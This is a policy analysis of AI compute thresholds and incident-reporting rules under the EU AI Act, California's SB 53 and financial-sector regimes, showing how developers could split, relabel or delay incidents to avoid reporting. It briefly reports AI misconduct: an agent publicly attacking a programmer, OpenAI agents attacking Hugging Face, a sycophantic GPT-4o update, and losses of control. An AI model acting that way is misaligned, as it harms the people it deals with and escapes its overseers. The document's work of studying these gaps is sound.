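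Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies another's model normally becomes responsible for the result only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations and then adds 2.5 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.05 × 10²⁵, so it must notify the Commission. If an unrelated company does the additional training instead, it uses only 31% of the original compute, and ordinarily neither company has to notify the Commission, even though the model may be identical. Hiring a contractor wouldn't avoid notification, because the Commission treats work done on a developer's behalf as the developer's own.

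The guidelines don't bind the courts, and the one-third figure is only an indicator of when a model has changed significantly. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so a developer planning a training run has good reason to follow them.

### Counting the operations for one model

For many language models, the Commission accepts the approximation

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text the model is trained on. A model with 120 billion parameters trained on 13 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (1.2 × 10¹¹) × (1.3 × 10¹³), or 9.36 × 10²⁴ operations. That is 6% below the EU limit.

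Suppose the developer also fine-tunes the model and trains it partly on synthetic data, meaning text written by another AI model. A model of the same size generated 3 trillion tokens, and the developer kept the best tenth. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, a third of what training takes. The developer also ran tests and failed experiments, and used distillation, which is training a model to imitate a larger one. The amounts below are in units of 10²⁴ operations, so the limit is 10.

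| Work | Operations | Does the Commission count it? | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training | 9.36 | Yes | 9.36 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 0.40 | Yes | 9.76 |
| Generating private synthetic data, including the discarded part | 0.72 | Yes | 10.48 |
| Safety tests and failed experiments | 1.00 | No | 10.48 |
| Training the larger model | 40.00 | No | 10.48 |

The compute used to generate the synthetic data takes the model over the limit. If that data were publicly available, the Commission wouldn't count this compute, and the total would fall to 9.76. A developer that wrongly counted only the compute for the data it kept would get 9.83. If the Commission counted everything in the table, the total would be more than five times the limit.

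Multiplying every figure by ten gives a model near California's limit. SB 53 refers to the original run and later modifications but doesn't mention synthetic data. On a narrow reading, the developer has used 9.76 × 10²⁵ operations and owes California no incident reports. Under the Commission's method, the total would be 1.048 × 10²⁶, and the developer would be covered.

Developers also have to estimate these amounts, often before training ends. The Commission accepts an estimate if, in the developer's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30%. A developer that honestly reports 9.76 × 10²⁴ may have used up to about 1.27 × 10²⁵. An outsider who later learned the true figure couldn't tell from the number alone whether the developer had aimed below the limit or made an ordinary error. The assumptions behind the estimate, which the Commission expects developers to document, would be better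 evidence.

### Nvidia's chips for China

The clearest documented case of reshaping a product to fit a technical limit comes from export controls on chips used to train AI. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export the most powerful of these chips to China. The rule applied only to chips that had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The processing score was the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

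Nvidia's A100 chip reached both limits. By November 2022 the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, which processed data as fast as the A100, but its link to other chips ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. In 2023 it added the H800, a version of its newer H100 with the link cut from 900 gigabytes per second to 400. A slower link hinders the training of large models, which uses thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, but engineers can partly work around it.

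Nvidia did this openly, telling Reuters that the A800 met the government's export test and that customers couldn't program it to exceed the limit. The adjustment was lawful, and the evidence of its purpose is unusually strong because Nvidia lowered the quantity the rule measured in existing products for the market where the rule applied.

In October 2023 the Commerce Department removed link speed from the test, so any chip with a processing score of 4,800 or more needed a licence, including both of these chips. The department also began measuring processing power relative to chip area, to stop buyers getting round the rule with large numbers of smaller chips. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored about 2,370, just below the 2,400 at which some lesser controls began. The government extended the licence requirement to the H20 in April 2025, but policy later loosened, and in January 2026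 the department began reviewing exports of more powerful chips to China, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case.

### Whether developers train below the limits on purpose

There is no publicly documented case of a developer deliberately keeping an AI model under a threshold to avoid duties. The claim that developers hold training runs below 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations for this reason rests on what they could do. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, described four techniques that can make a model more capable without a matching rise in training compute: fine-tuning, reusing existing models, enlarging a trained model, and using more compute when people run the model. They called these potential loopholes and did not report that any developer had used them to escape a rule.

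Later rules have narrowed some of these loopholes. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and other material modifications, and the Commission counts the compute used to produce any existing weights that a developer builds into a new model. Distillation is still a loophole. Pistillo and Villalobos recommended assuming that reusing a model can save up to about ten times the training compute, but the Commission does not count the compute used to train the larger model that a distilled model learns from. An earlier New York State Senate text would have covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute, but the 2026 version drops that clause.

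The count also excludes compute used when people run a model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that would normally take 10²⁶ training operations but might need only 10²⁴ if the model reasons for longer or makes many attempts. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that cutting training compute by a factor of about 100 usually takes 100 to 1,000 times more compute at the time of use. A developer that did this only to avoid incident reports would need the extra compute for every question its users asked. A better reason to do it is that longer reasoning helps models solve harder problems.

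Training methods that use less compute can also keep a capable model below a limit. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the parameters in use gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU limit. DeepSeek had a strong reason to save compute regardless of EU law, because export controls had made the best chips hard to get.

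Even a fall in training compute from one model to the next can happen for reasons other than avoiding a threshold. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, because additional training after the initial run was bringing better returns. OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice that summer, so it probably wasn't trying to avoid the EU's duties.

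The number of models above the EU limit is also evidence against widespread avoidance. Pistillo and Villalobos put it at around 20 at the end of 2024, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were expected to exceed the limit within months. The limit has stayed at 10²⁵, while the compute used for leading models has doubled about every six months, or 64-fold over three years at that rate, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A developer competing for the lead could hardly stay below a fixed limit for long, so avoidance is more plausible for a smaller company planning a model near 10²⁵.

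France and Germany openly pressed the Commission to raise the limit and ease the burden on local firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. By April 2026 the Commission hadn't committed to a change.

The absence of a documented case is weak evidence that none exists. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and there are too few large models for a bunching estimate, especially when compute figures can be off by up to 30%. Better evidence of threshold evasion would be an internal message explaining why a run stopped early, or a smaller model built only for Europe, as Nvidia built the A800 for China.

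The EU's rules give developers more to avoid than California's. The Commission can now restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A model below 10²⁵ operations may still be covered, because the Commission can designate it if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

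California has no such power, because legislators removed a provision from SB 53 that would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. A highly capable model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations therefore stays outside the law until legislators change it. In the bill's findings, legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies may one day pose "significant catastrophic risk" and that California might then need additional legislation.

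## How an AI incident could be split, relabelled or delayed

No public evidence has emerged that an AI developer deliberately split, relabelled or delayed an incident to avoid a duty to notify. This is only weakly reassuring, because SB 53's reporting duty is less than a year old and its reports are exempt from the public records law. Ways to evade a rule can be found in its wording before anyone uses them, and a hypothetical incident makes them easier to see.

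Suppose three health products run on one AI model: dosing software for hospitals, an app for pharmacies and an assistant for home carers. The model sometimes confuses milligrams with micrograms. Between March and July the wrong doses seriously injure 60 people, 38 in the United States and 22 in Canada. On 31 May, after complaints from hospitals, the developer updates the model and believes it has fixed the fault, but the injuries continue. The law requires a report if a model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of "more than 50 people" in "a single incident".

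This imaginary law takes its threshold and unit of account from SB 53 but covers more kinds of event. SB 53 itself probably wouldn't cover the dosing fault, since the model didn't help make a weapon, commit an unsupervised crime or evade anyone's control. Serious harm to one person's health meets the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident, so a developer would gain little under that law by dividing the 60.

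### Seven ways to count 60 people

| What counts as one incident | Number of incidents | Most people in any one | Report due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patient's dose | 60 | 1 | No |
| One customer, such as a hospital group | 10 | 14 | No |
| One calendar month | 5 | 17 | No |
| One product | 3 | 27 | No |
| One version of the model | 2 | 34 | No |
| One country | 2 | 38 | No |
| One fault | 1 | 60 | Yes |

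The developer has to report only if the fault itself counts as the incident. Larger events are harder to split, because when N people are divided into m groups, the largest group has at least N/m people. If the fault had injured 600 people, at least one month would have 120 or more injuries, and at least one customer would have 60 or more. But counting each dose as a separate incident would keep every incident below the threshold, however many people were injured.

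In the earlier model of when splitting is worthwhile, k is the burden of each extra piece, such as another trip to the bank. Here k is close to zero, because the injuries happened separately and the developer only has to leave them separate. The penalty F may also be zero if the developer honestly interprets an unclear term in its own favour.

SB 53 has no provision for adding related incidents together, as Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*. The developer could argue that an incident, in ordinary speech, happens at one place and time, so 60 patients treated by different staff over five months are 60 incidents. A regulator could reply that one faulty model caused all the injuries, and that a law against catastrophes makes little sense if it excludes slow ones. The regulator would have a better case under the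 OECD's definition of an incident, which includes a "series of events".

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) list the problem as unsolved in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. They ask when an AI incident begins and ends, whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model spreads across many people or deployments. The dosing fault raises all three questions. When the developer installed its update, it could reasonably have closed its file on the incident, with 34 people injured. It might then have opened a second file for the 26 people injured in June and July. The failed repair would have split the count without anyone intending it.

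The official forms leave an incident's dates open to interpretation. Sidhu and colleagues found that the European Commission's template has fields for an incident's start date, end date and date of detection but doesn't formally define them. The end date could be the day the developer fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. SB 53 requires its reporting form to include "the date of the critical safety incident", but a fault that lasts five months has no single date.

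A regulator who suspected deliberate splitting could compare how the developer counted incidents for different purposes. If its engineers recorded one fault and wrote one repair, but its lawyers opened a separate file for each of three products, the lawyers would need to explain why. The reason might be that each product had its own contract. An email proposing three files to keep each total under 50 would be much stronger evidence of deliberate splitting.

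### Taking ten people off the count

The developer could also accept that the fault is one incident and dispute who belongs in it. It has to remove only ten of the 60 people to reach 50, which is not "more than 50". Suppose 28 of the cases are open to argument:

| What happened | Label that would remove the case | People |
|---|---|---|
| Staff overrode a warning about the dose | User error | 8 |
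| The customer was still trying out the product | Test, not deployment | 5 |
| The patient was already gravely ill | The model did not materially contribute | 9 |
| Prompt treatment prevented lasting harm | Near miss | 6 |

Applying one label is not enough to avoid the reporting requirement, because excluding even the largest group leaves 51 people. Any two labels are enough, and applying all four reduces the count to 32.

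User error is the weakest label, because a model can contribute materially to an injury even if a nurse also made a mistake. But a developer could still argue about the wording. Tech Policy Press' *California's new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections* calls SB 53's standard ambiguous about whether it covers human error or a weakness in a product's design.

Whether a test counts depends on the rule. SB 53's exclusion for certain evaluations covers only deception, so under similar wording the five patients in the trial would still count. A rule that covered only "deployed" systems would leave them out, giving the developer a reason to keep calling a product a trial after hundreds of patients were using it.

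The gravely ill patients are harder to classify. Gomez and colleagues regard the material contribution requirement in California's SB 53 as stricter than the EU's test, which includes indirect causes. The EU code of practice also covers cases where the model's role is only reasonably likely or, for a death, only suspected. If nobody can establish whether the wrong dose or the illness caused the harm, a developer can leave the patient out under a test like California's but should report the case under the code.

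How the last six patients are classified depends on what makes an injury serious. A day in intensive care followed by a full recovery could count as a serious injury or a near miss. Neither SB 53 nor the binding text of the AI Act requires a developer to report a near miss as such. Gomez and colleagues add that near misses are hard to distinguish from minor incidents, and that harm averted by a working safeguard differs from harm averted by luck.

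### When the developer discovers the incident

SB 53's 15 days run from "discovering the critical safety incident", in the text reproduced by the legal site Counsel Stack. In the example, the developer learns about the dosing fault in stages:

| Possible start of the clock | Date | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| The fault injures the 51st person | 4 July | 19 July |
| The developer has records of 51 injuries | 12 August | 27 August |
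| Its staff connect all three products to the same fault | 10 September | 25 September |
| An outside laboratory confirms the cause | 30 November | 15 December |

The first date is too early for a rule based on discovery, but the developer could defend any of the others. Choosing the last date instead of the second would give the developer another 110 days. But the last date would be very hard to defend under New York's "reasonable belief" test, because the developer's own staff had connected the injuries in September.

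Some developers might say they were waiting for complete information. SB 53 weakens this excuse because it lets a developer file an amended report if it learns more after the first one.

Starting the reporting clock only once the cause is proven could delay a report indefinitely, because even a developer with full access to its own model may not be sure of the cause. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that the cause wasn't obvious even to OpenAI, which could say only that several changes that each seemed beneficial may have caused the problem together.

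A narrow investigation can lower the total as well as delay it. If the developer asks its reviewers to examine only June and July, they will find 26 injured people. It might limit the review to avoid the threshold, or because a longer one costs more. It may have deleted the earlier logs to protect patients' privacy. Sidhu and colleagues, who recommend keeping as little sensitive data as possible, acknowledge that this can leave too little detail to trace an incident. A regulator would want to know when the developer chose its deletion period and whether it kept deleting logs after the first complaints.

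### Many copies, thin harm and private records

Faulty medicines and car parts also injure people in different places, but injuries involving AI are harder to connect. Companies can build many products on one model and sell them under their own names, so a patient in Toronto and a pharmacist in Texas may not know they used the same model. The same behaviour can also appear in models from different developers, and then no single company can see the whole pattern.

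Harm may be spread across many conversations. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07% of its weekly users, or some 560,000 people, showed signs of psychosis or mania. These are warning signs, which ChatGPT may not have caused. But if conversations with it seriously harmed one in 10,000 of those people, 56 people would have been seriously harmed, though no single conversation would have harmed more than one.

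It might be impossible to name any of the 56. Suppose 100 people in a large group of users would normally be hospitalised for a psychiatric crisis in a year, and 160 are. Chance would typically move the number by about 10, so something else has probably caused an excess of about 60. As with the companies just below the $75 million limit, the data can show the excess without identifying who belongs to it. The developer could truthfully say of every patient that it doesn't know whether its model contributed. The comparison could also mislead, because people who are already becoming ill may turn to a chatbot more often.

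Gomez and colleagues conclude that the usual test of cause, whether the harm would have happened without the AI, is nearly impossible to apply to a single conversation of this kind. They suggest also asking whether a pattern of interaction produces harm at an unusual rate. Only someone with data on many conversations, usually the developer, can answer that.

Developers hold most of the other evidence too. Ezell and colleagues explain that incident databases rely largely on public information, which leaves out the reasoning an AI agent writes as it works and the record of what it did online. Gomez and colleagues found that their own research most consistently lacked developers' logs and internal safety assessments, and they argue that companies are unlikely to hand these over unless the law requires it.

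But in the example, the developer can see the doses its model recommended, while the hospitals know what happened to the patients. An honest developer could therefore fail to notice that an incident had crossed the threshold because nobody had told it about the injuries. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, a summary by Gomez and Machado, recommends working out who can observe each stage of an incident before deciding who must report it. Outsiders also notice failures that automated monitoring misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents.

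### Ten real incidents in a stress test

Gomez and colleagues examined how rules of this kind cope with real events. They wanted to know when an incident needs a response from more than one country. From 27 possible considerations, drawn from AI laws, incident databases and fields such as finance and public health, they chose eight criteria for an assessor to apply in order:

1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
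2. Does the rule cover this kind of system?
3. Has a model given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, has someone taken the weights of a dangerous model, or has its developer lost confirmed control of it?
4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, the assessor adds their harm together.
5. Has any one type of harm reached the fourth or fifth level of a five-level scale?
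6. Does harm that crosses borders require an international response?
7. Does harm that has stopped spreading but cannot be undone affect other countries?
8. Has a near miss revealed a weakness that other systems may share?

An incident that meets the third, fifth or seventh criterion goes to other countries for a joint response, which the paper calls escalation. Meeting the sixth can lead to escalation or to an alert, which only passes on information or offers help. Meeting the eighth leads to an alert. The assessor discards all other incidents. The researchers then applied these steps to ten documented incidents, changing details such as the number of countries affected to see when the outcome changed.

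| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-linked hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage in several countries | Escalate |
| Users of xAI's Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent, some of them children, at up to 6,700 images an hour | Escalate |
| Users of several companies' chatbots showed signs of psychological harm | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence funded an influence campaign that used AI to write fake news | Escalate |
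| A linked network planted Russian propaganda online for AI models to absorb in training | Escalate |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, exposed 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
| An AI agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert |
| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged ricin plot in which AI's role was unknown | Discard |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
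| OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities to violent chats by a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |

The criteria worked best for a single severe event with a traceable cause, such as the espionage campaign, and less well when harm accumulated. Gomez and colleagues rated a typical Grok image at severity level 2 or 3, and the whole stream of images at 4 or 5. A rule applied to each image separately would never have triggered escalation. The researchers concluded that both SB 53 and the EU AI Act risk missing cumulative harm in this way.

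They also found that waiting for confirmed harm can make a report too late, because a developer may detect the theft of a model's weights but never learn what the thief did with them. In the school shooting case, OpenAI had closed the user's account but judged that the chats did not meet its own threshold of a credible and imminent risk. The assessors discarded the case because AI might have helped detect the danger but had not caused it.

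The dosing fault would meet the fourth criterion because all the injuries share a technical cause, but the total depends on how an assessor reads the time limit, which is about 30 days for technical causes. If each injury only has to follow another within that time, all 60 could form one cluster. If the assessor counts only injuries from the past 30 days, the total can never exceed 32, the number in May and June combined. If the update had stopped the injuries for five weeks, even the first reading would have produced two clusters, of 34 and 26. The case would still qualify for escalation under the sixth criterion once someone confirmed injuries in both countries.

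The test's ten incidents are too few to show how often real rules fail, and the researchers picked them partly to expose difficult cases, so the five escalations don't imply that half of all AI incidents need an international response. The same researchers designed the criteria, applied them and judged whether the answers were right. They acknowledge that other assessors might have decided differently, and propose exercises with a wider range of participants.

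Some of the results are also hard to reconcile. The second criterion excludes no type of system, yet the assessors discarded the military case as out of scope. In one passage, the Grok images meet the severity criterion once the assessor adds them together. In another, neither the images nor the psychological harm reaches level 4, and both cases escalate because the harm crossed borders. The two Russian cases share an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, so the count of ten incidents depends on where one ends and the next begins.

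The researchers also did not test for evasion. They considered including intent among the criteria but left it out because an assessor can rarely establish it in the first hours. This is sensible for deciding how to respond, since patients need the same help whether or not the developer has hidden something. But the results therefore show where a rule would miss an incident and can't show whether any developer has exploited that gap.

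### From the developer to another government

Even a prompt report to California might not reach Canada. SB 53 allows the state's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services to pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but it doesn't require them to or set a deadline. Before passing a report on, they must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The law's list of recipients doesn't include foreign governments, so federal officials would have to decide whether to tell Canada.

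Any one of these decisions can stop the information from reaching Canada. If, to use invented figures, the developer had a 60% chance of reporting, California a 70% chance of passing the report on and Washington a 50% chance of telling Canada, Canada would have a 21% chance (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5) of hearing this way. A strict duty on the developer therefore achieves little for other countries if the later steps are optional.

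Governments can also split, relabel and delay. If each country counts only the injuries on its own territory, the United States has 38 and Canada has 22, so neither passes the threshold. A government might call the fault a domestic medical matter, or wait for its own experts to confirm the cause. It may want to protect a valuable company, but silence can also be justified if attackers could exploit the flaw, because sharing the details before the developer has fixed it might put more people at risk.

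*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would speed up the first report. Before releasing a powerful system, a developer would have to set out the claims that support its national security case. It would then have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, defined as any event that weakens one of those claims. The duty to report wouldn't depend on a count of injuries, though the developer could still dispute whether an event had weakened a claim. A fast first report would give the government time to warn others but wouldn't require it to.

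Canada has some protection because the injured patients are in its hospitals. Its doctors might notice the overdoses and trace them to a product, much as Swedish workers noticed the fallout from Chernobyl. They would find it harder to discover that two other products used the same model. In a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and others expect many governments to want incident reports when AI models cause serious harm within their borders. A duty to report directly to each affected country would avoid the second step, though the developer would also have to follow several definitions and deadlines.

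### Why a developer might report anyway

Developers have disclosed incidents when no law clearly required it. OpenAI did so after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic and Meta have disclosed their own incidents. The estimate of 560,000 users with signs of psychosis or mania is known only because OpenAI published it.

This record suggests that developers don't hide everything they can. It can't show how much they disclose, because it leaves out the incidents they kept to themselves. Hugging Face had also announced the attack before OpenAI did, so staying silent would have been risky for OpenAI. A company that discloses voluntarily can choose the timing, the label and the period it describes. Companies' public commitments also vary. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) reports that OpenAI described formal plans for responding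 to safety incidents, while the institute found no information about a serious incident reporting framework at Google DeepMind.

Concealment is also difficult when many people each know part of what happened. If each of the ten customers in the example had an independent 10% chance of making its injuries public, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A single customer could reveal at most 14 injuries, but a journalist or lawyer might then look for the rest.

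Employees may also report violations. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law protects any employee who does so, including those who don't manage catastrophic risks, but only under a California employment contract. Uncertainty about what counts as one incident weakens this protection further, because an engineer who thinks that 60 injuries are one incident can't be sure that leaving them out is a violation.

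Lawsuits could cost a developer that conceals an incident much more than the official penalty. Injured patients can sue whether or not the developer owed the state a report, and a court can order the developer to produce its internal records. If those records show that engineers had traced every injury to one fault, the decision to count injuries separately for each product will look worse than the original mistake. Uber's security chief, for example, was convicted for hiding a hack that he had not caused.

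These pressures are strongest when the victims know they have been hurt and can identify the product. The 60 patients have medical records and a dose to compare with the correct one. Someone whose illness worsened during months of conversations with a chatbot may never suspect a connection, and so would have nothing to leak or sue over. The chance of detection, p, is therefore probably lowest for thinly spread harm, which is also the easiest kind to keep below a threshold of 50 people in a single incident.

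## Adding related events together and punishing deliberate splitting

A law can deal with splitting directly in two ways. An aggregation rule adds related events together before comparing them with the threshold, whatever the reason they are separate. A purpose-based clause lets a court or regulator ignore a split made to avoid the duty. US cash law uses both. Banks add up a customer's deposits for the day, and the structuring offence covers deposits spread over several days or banks. SB 53 does neither for incidents, so the developer in the dosing example could count 60 injuries as 60 incidents.

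### Three choices in an aggregation rule

An aggregation rule must specify what links events, over what period, and which quantities to add up. The most detailed rule for incidents applies to European banks, insurers and other financial firms. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required them to report major computer failures and major cyberattacks. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) treats recurring minor incidents as one major incident if they happen at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause, and together meet the tests for a major incident.

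*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) sets a similar rule under NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, for cloud providers, search engines, social networks and some other digital businesses. It has the same conditions on cause and timing, but it adds up only the company's financial loss. In the United States, the SEC (2023) requires listed companies to disclose a material "cybersecurity incident" and defines that term to include "a series of related unauthorized occurrences".

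| | DORA | NIS2 rule | SEC rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What links the events | Same apparent root cause | Same apparent root cause | They are "related", for example by attacker or by vulnerability |
| Period | At least two within six months | At least two within six months | None stated |
| What the company adds up | Customers, transactions, downtime, costs and other effects | Financial loss | Anything that matters to a reasonable investor |
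| Duty to look for links | Every month, except for the smallest firms | None stated | None stated |

Whether related events reach a reporting threshold can depend on which quantity is added up. Suppose a payment company with two million customers has three outages in four months, all from the same software fault. Each lasts 50 minutes, affects a different group of 40,000 customers and costs the company €40,000.

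| Measure | Each outage | All three | Limit under DORA | Limit under the NIS2 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downtime | 50 minutes | 150 minutes | More than 2 hours | Not added up |
| Customers | 40,000 | 120,000 | More than 100,000 | Not added up |
| Cost | €40,000 | €120,000 | More than €100,000 | More than €500,000 |

Under DORA, exceeding two of these limits is enough if the fault affects a critical service, so the company must report the three outages as one major incident. Under the NIS2 method, the company reports nothing unless €120,000 exceeds 5% of its annual turnover. If the same 40,000 customers suffered all three outages, DORA's text is unclear on whether to count 40,000 or 120,000, but the downtime and the cost would still exceed their limits.

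Under the NIS2 rule, one death or considerable damage to one person's health makes an incident reportable by itself. There is less need to add up injuries, because splitting an event cannot bring it below a threshold of one.

The right way to link events depends on what kind they are. A shared cause suits accidents, as well as attacks in which several hackers exploit one weakness. A shared actor suits attacks by one hacker who exploits a different weakness each time. A shared purpose can link a series of deposits, but not software faults, which have no purpose. *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), the European Commission's draft guidance on AI incidents, quotes a definition of widespread breaches of the law from the EU's AI Act that combines several links. The breaches must have common features, happen at the same time in at least three member states and come from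 the same operator. The draft also notes that the Act defines a "serious incident" but never an "incident", so the Act contains no general test of when two harmful events count as one.

The SEC first proposed a separate duty to disclose small incidents that had become material in total. Companies objected that they would have to keep and compare records of every minor intrusion. Some asked the SEC to limit the duty to attacks by the same actor or on the same vulnerability, and others to incidents within a period of one or two years. The SEC dropped the proposal as vague and hard to apply, but it still wanted to stop companies from avoiding disclosure by splitting up related events, so it added the phrase about related occurrences to the definition. But the final rule applies when a company "finds" that related intrusions have affected it materially, which may never happen if the company doesn't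 compare its small intrusions.

The SEC also rejected some companies' request that the rule cover only systems they operate themselves, because a company could then have escaped the rule by contracting out all its information technology.

### The dosing fault under the European rule

Suppose the imaginary law in the dosing example kept its threshold of more than 50 people but added DORA's rule on recurring incidents. All 60 injuries happened within five months, which is within the rule's time limit. Whether they are added together would then depend on how the developer describes their cause.

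| Cause in the developer's records | Largest group with one cause | Report due? |
|---|---|---|
| The model confuses milligrams with micrograms | 60 | Yes |
| Staff error in 8 cases, the model's confusion in the rest | 52 | Yes |
| The original fault until May, then a failed repair | 34 | No |
| A separate design fault in each of the three products | 27 | No |
| Poor staff training at each customer | 14 | No |
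| Too little testing before release | 60, plus injuries from other untested faults | Yes |

Several of these descriptions could be true at once. The model confused the units, the repair failed, and each product displayed the dose in a way that let the error through. An aggregation rule therefore shifts the argument from what counts as one incident to what counts as one cause. This is an improvement because engineers investigate causes for their own reasons and leave records of their findings. The word "apparent" also helps the regulator, because the developer can't wait for proof of the cause before adding the injuries together.

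The rule is unclear on this point because its preamble refers to incidents with a "similar" apparent root cause, while the binding article requires the "same" one. The failed repair might count as similar to the original fault but not the same.

Gomez and colleagues propose a broader link for AI, grouping incidents by a shared technical, capability or contextual cause, with a different time period for each. A regulator might then group dosing errors by two separately built models because both lacked the same ability. But wider categories will more often group events that have little to do with each other.

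If the developer has to count injuries within a moving six-month period, it never has to report a fault that injures people at a steady rate of up to about 8.3 a month (50 ÷ 6). A fault that injures eight people a month, for example, harms 96 in a year but never more than 48 in any six months. With a twelve-month period, the limit would fall to about 4.2 a month. The text could also mean that two injuries within six months start a chain, which keeps growing as long as the fault continues. On that reading, the developer would reach 56 injuries in the seventh month and have to report. A drafter who wants to catch slow harm should say which reading applies.

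Aggregation also adds up only what the threshold measures, so it can't fill gaps in what the threshold covers. If nobody was hurt in the 80 or more losses of control that California alleges at OpenAI, their total under SB 53's injury test is still zero, however closely related they were.

### How the rule has worked for European banks

In *DORA Incident Reporting* (2025), AFME, a trade body for large banks in Europe, asked for the recurrence rule to be removed only six months after it took effect. AFME said the rule caused complexity, cost and confusion. A bank may record the root cause of an incident as "change management", meaning something went wrong when staff altered a system. That label could cover a weak control, a problem in one service or an employee's slip, so the rule can group incidents that have almost nothing in common. AFME said supervisors could spot trends in recurring incidents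 with other tools.

In *DORA Compliance*, written when the rule was still a draft, the consultancy Protiviti pointed out another difficulty: firms would have to analyse the root cause of every incident, however minor, to know which ones shared a cause. Protiviti thought this unworkable and expected firms to choose which incidents to analyse. That choice brings back some of the discretion that the rule was meant to remove, because a firm that analyses few small incidents will find few that recur.

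AFME represents the firms that bear the cost, so its complaint that the rule catches trivial events is to be expected, but it is plausible because DORA's limits are low for a large bank. A year later, in *DORA Incident Reporting* (2026), AFME complained about the work of sorting every incident and asked for changes to the tests for downtime, cost and geographical spread. It didn't repeat the request about recurring incidents. Banks may have adapted to the rule, or they may have decided that other parts of DORA cost them more.

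The supervisors are more positive about the system as a whole. The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) counted 3,383 major incidents in 2025, or 0.18 for each firm covered. Two thirds caused little or no disruption to customers and transactions, which the authorities took as a sign that firms had contained them well. The same figure could equally support AFME's view that the limits are too low. The authorities also found that firms applied the rules differently across sectors and countries. In one small sector, a single firm's unusual reading of the criteria pushed up the total.

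Each firm compares only its own losses with the thresholds. When a shared supplier fails, every firm whose losses pass the thresholds must report, so one failure can be reported as dozens of major incidents. If the same failure does a little harm at each of a hundred firms, none has to report, even though the total may be large. An AI law that put the reporting duty on the hospitals and pharmacies using the dosing model would have the same weakness, because the worst-affected customer had only 14 injured patients. The developer is better placed to add up the injuries, provided its customers have to tell it about them.

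This evidence shows that firms across an entire industry can operate such a rule, though they dislike the cost. It doesn't establish whether the rule has caught anyone who split an incident on purpose.

### Clauses that look at purpose

The practice of looking past the form of a transaction has its longest history in tax law. *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), a US Supreme Court case, concerned a woman who wanted to sell shares that her company owned. If the company had given her the shares directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead, she created a second company, moved the shares into it, closed it within days and claimed the lower tax on a capital gain. Each step matched the words of the statute. The court held that the second company had no business purpose and that the law's special treatment of reorganisations did not cover it.

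US courts also use the step-transaction doctrine, under which they treat several steps as one. They have three tests for doing so:

- whether the taxpayer had a binding commitment to take the later steps when taking the first
- whether the taxpayer intended all the steps from the start as parts of a single result
- whether the early steps would have been pointless without the later ones

The Jerusalem buyers who already planned to knock down the wall between two adjacent flats when they bought them would probably fail the test of intended result, but they would probably pass if they had not thought of doing so until five years later.

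General anti-avoidance rules put similar ideas into statute. Since 2010 the US tax code has required certain transactions to meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position, apart from tax, and to have a substantial purpose other than saving tax. The penalty for failing is 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer didn't disclose the relevant facts. The UK's rule, from 2013, applies only to arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action. The tax authority has to prove this and must first ask an independent panel for its opinion.

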